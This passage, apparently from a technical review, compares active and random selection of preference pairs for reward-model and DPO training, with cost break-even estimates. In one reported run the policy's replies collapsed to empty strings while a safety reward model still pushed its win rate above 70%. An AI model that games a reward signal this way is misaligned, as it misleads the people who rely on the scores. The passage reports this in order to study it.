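They measured this lead as a percentage of the other rule's gain over a random reply. If a random reply scores 0, the reply picked by the other rule's reward model scores 1.0, and the reply picked by the near-tie rule's model scores 1.1, the lead is 10%. A small difference can therefore look large when the other rule's model barely beats a random reply. They also didn't train the language model in this test, so it shows that chosen labels can produce a better reward model but leaves open whether they produce a better policy.

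### Choosing prompts instead of pairs

A learner can also save labels by skipping prompts that would teach it little. If a model answers "Are you an AI assistant?" in nearly the same way every time, a comparison of two answers has little to show. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, measure this with

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big],$$

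which is the variance of the predicted chance of winning across pairs of the model's own replies. In practice they sample five replies and predict the winners with an existing reward model. If only two replies are sampled and their rewards differ by 2 points, the two predicted chances are 88% and 12% and the variance is 0.145. If the rewards differ by 0.2 points, it is 0.0025.

They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times $\mathrm{PVar}^{1/3}$. In the example, the second prompt's limit is about a quarter of the first's. The limit is only an upper one, so a prompt with high variance can still produce a small update. Large updates also don't always improve the model.

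In the main test, a reward model supplied the labels. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.2 to 3.4 points over training on a random half, across two models and two datasets. Both halves used the same number of labels, so the test doesn't measure how many labels this selection could save.

A second test comes closer to measuring a saving in labels. A model trained on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts reached a win rate of 37.0%, while one trained on all of them peaked at 36.5%. The test had no random 10% for comparison, so it can't show whether the selection helped or whether any 10% would have done nearly as well. Guo and colleagues also describe the labels as human annotations, but Melikidze and colleagues say that a model judge scored the replies in UltraFeedback.

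### Online DPO with random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used online DPO, where the current policy generates new replies throughout training. Their active rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy's replies are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. They compared this rule with random selection, using the same number of labels for each.

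Three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5 acted as judges, and the tasks covered harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. In each setting, the researchers ran training three times and measured the win rate against the starting model. Training on random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. It was ahead in all six combinations with GPT-5 judges, so "no consistent gain" understates how poorly active selection did with those judges. The largest of those six gaps was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where the win rate was 85% with random pairs and 66% with chosen pairs.

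The researchers also checked general ability with seven standard benchmarks and found an exception, Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With random pairs, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point.

Win rates alone would have hidden such failures. In one Gemma-2B run, all 16 sampled replies were empty by step 500, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. The judge was a safety reward model, which presumably scored empty replies as harmless.

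Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make training more stable in fragile settings like this one, but the evidence is thin. Llama-3.2-3B showed the same pattern on harmlessness with one judge, but the opposite on instruction following, where active selection lost 9.4 points and random selection gained 1.1. Over all 27 combinations, random pairs led to average losses of more than nine points six times, and actively selected pairs did so three times. The spread in each case is roughly what one failed run out of three would produce. That would mean 6 failures in 81 runs with random selection and 3 in 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be chance.

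### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the rules estimate reward gaps. Both DRTS and the rule in Oh and colleagues select pairs with large gaps, but DRTS takes its estimates from a separate reward model that was good from the start, while Oh and colleagues use the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The policy equals the reference when training begins, so every gap is zero and the choice of pair is arbitrary. Later, their rule favours pairs that the policy already separates.

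The candidate replies differ just as much. Thirty models of very different sizes produce good and bad answers to almost any prompt, while several samples from one policy are likely to be similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues found that DRTS did substantially worse when only the 15 largest models supplied replies, but stayed competitive with just the five largest and five smallest. Oh and colleagues argue instead that fresh samples from the current policy are so informative that a random pair is good enough. Under both explanations, the selection rule has little to choose between when the candidates are all alike.

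They also argue that modern models learn so much in pretraining that selection has little left to add. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 8-billion-parameter model, which was larger than any of theirs, gained so much from DRTS. It is not yet known whether selection helps policies that are much larger.

Whether a selection method beats random pairs also depends on whether we measure the reward model or the policy. InfoMax produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs but a worse policy, and DeltaQwen did the reverse. The near-tie rule's success with reward models is therefore weak evidence that it would help with DPO, which seems to work better with the opposite kind of pair.

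Finally, only the test of the near-tie rule used human labels. In one check on AlpacaEval 2, Melikidze and colleagues' judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time. A model judge that compares fixed scores always gives the same answer for a given pair, whereas people disagree with each other, most of all on near ties. Rules that choose pairs with large gaps would probably lose less from this disagreement.

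### When do saved labels pay for the extra computing?

Let $\ell$ be the price of a label, and let $g_r$ and $g_a$ be the computing cost per label with random and active selection. If active selection needs only a fraction $f$ of the labels for the same result, it is cheaper when

$$f\,(\ell + g_a) < \ell + g_r.$$

Oh and colleagues measured 8.95 seconds per cycle of querying and updating for random selection and 180.93 seconds for their active rule, on one Nvidia H200 processor. At an assumed $3 per hour, a cycle costs $0.007 and $0.151 respectively. They describe these as times per query but define a cycle as covering a whole batch, so the table shows the saving needed to break even for both one label per cycle and 64, their training batch size. The label prices are also assumptions, except in the first row, which uses the labelling speed that Christiano and colleagues reported.

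| Comparison | Price per label | Labels to save, 1 per cycle | Labels to save, 64 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short clips at minimum wage | $0.007 | 91% | 23% |
| Two replies, 2 minutes at $30 an hour | $1 | 12% | 0.2% |
| Two expert answers, 20 minutes at $90 an hour | $30 | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

A rule that is 20 times slower can therefore be well worth using when people supply the labels, provided that it saves labels. With the GPT-5 judges it saved none, so it would not be worthwhile at any label price.

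When a model judges the replies, active selection uses more computing to collect its data than random selection, even with five-sixths fewer labels. Melikidze and colleagues estimate 600 GPU-hours to write all the replies, 600 to judge them all and 32 for the selection loop, or about 1.2 GPU-seconds to write one reply and the same to judge it. Random selection needs only two replies per prompt, which take 4.7 GPU-seconds to write and judge. Active selection needs all 30 replies before it can choose, which brings its total to about 40 GPU-seconds per prompt. So 10,000 chosen pairs take about 110 GPU-hours, and 60,000 random pairs take 79, though fine-tuning on the smaller dataset would offset some of the difference. If people label the same pairs for $1 each, the total cost is about $10,300 for the chosen pairs and $60,100 for the random ones.

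Collecting fewer labels doesn't always reduce raters' working time. If a random pair takes a rater 60 seconds and a near tie takes 90, a rule that favours near ties has to need a third fewer labels to keep the working time the same. Pairs with an obvious winner are probably quicker to judge, which would be a further advantage for DRTS and DeltaUCB, but these experiments didn't time raters. Active selection can also leave raters waiting while the model updates between rounds. At 64 pairs per batch, 10,000 labels require 157 rounds.

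### From single replies to whole trajectories

The same break-even formula applies to trajectories, but generating and comparing them both cost more. Suppose an agent run costs $2 to generate and a rater needs an hour, at $30, to compare two runs. A random pair then costs $34 to generate and label. Choosing the pair from 30 runs raises the cost to $90 per label, so active selection has to save 62% of the labels to break even. With ten runs, it has to save 32%. Selecting from existing runs avoids the extra generation cost, and it may be the only option when the conversations involve real users, who won't repeat the same request 30 times.

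The size of the saving doesn't carry over in the same way. A rule that picks the pair with the largest reward gap has a problem with trajectories, because luck also creates gaps. In the earlier example, an assistant that asks a clarifying question earns 2 points if the user replies and −1 if the user gives up, while an instant answer always earns 1. Among many such conversations, the largest gap is between two in which the assistant asked the same question and only the user behaved differently. The rule would send that pair to the rater, and the label wouldn't help determine whether the assistant should ask. Comparing batches of runs, as BSAD does, would reduce the effect of luck, but each candidate would then require several runs instead of one.
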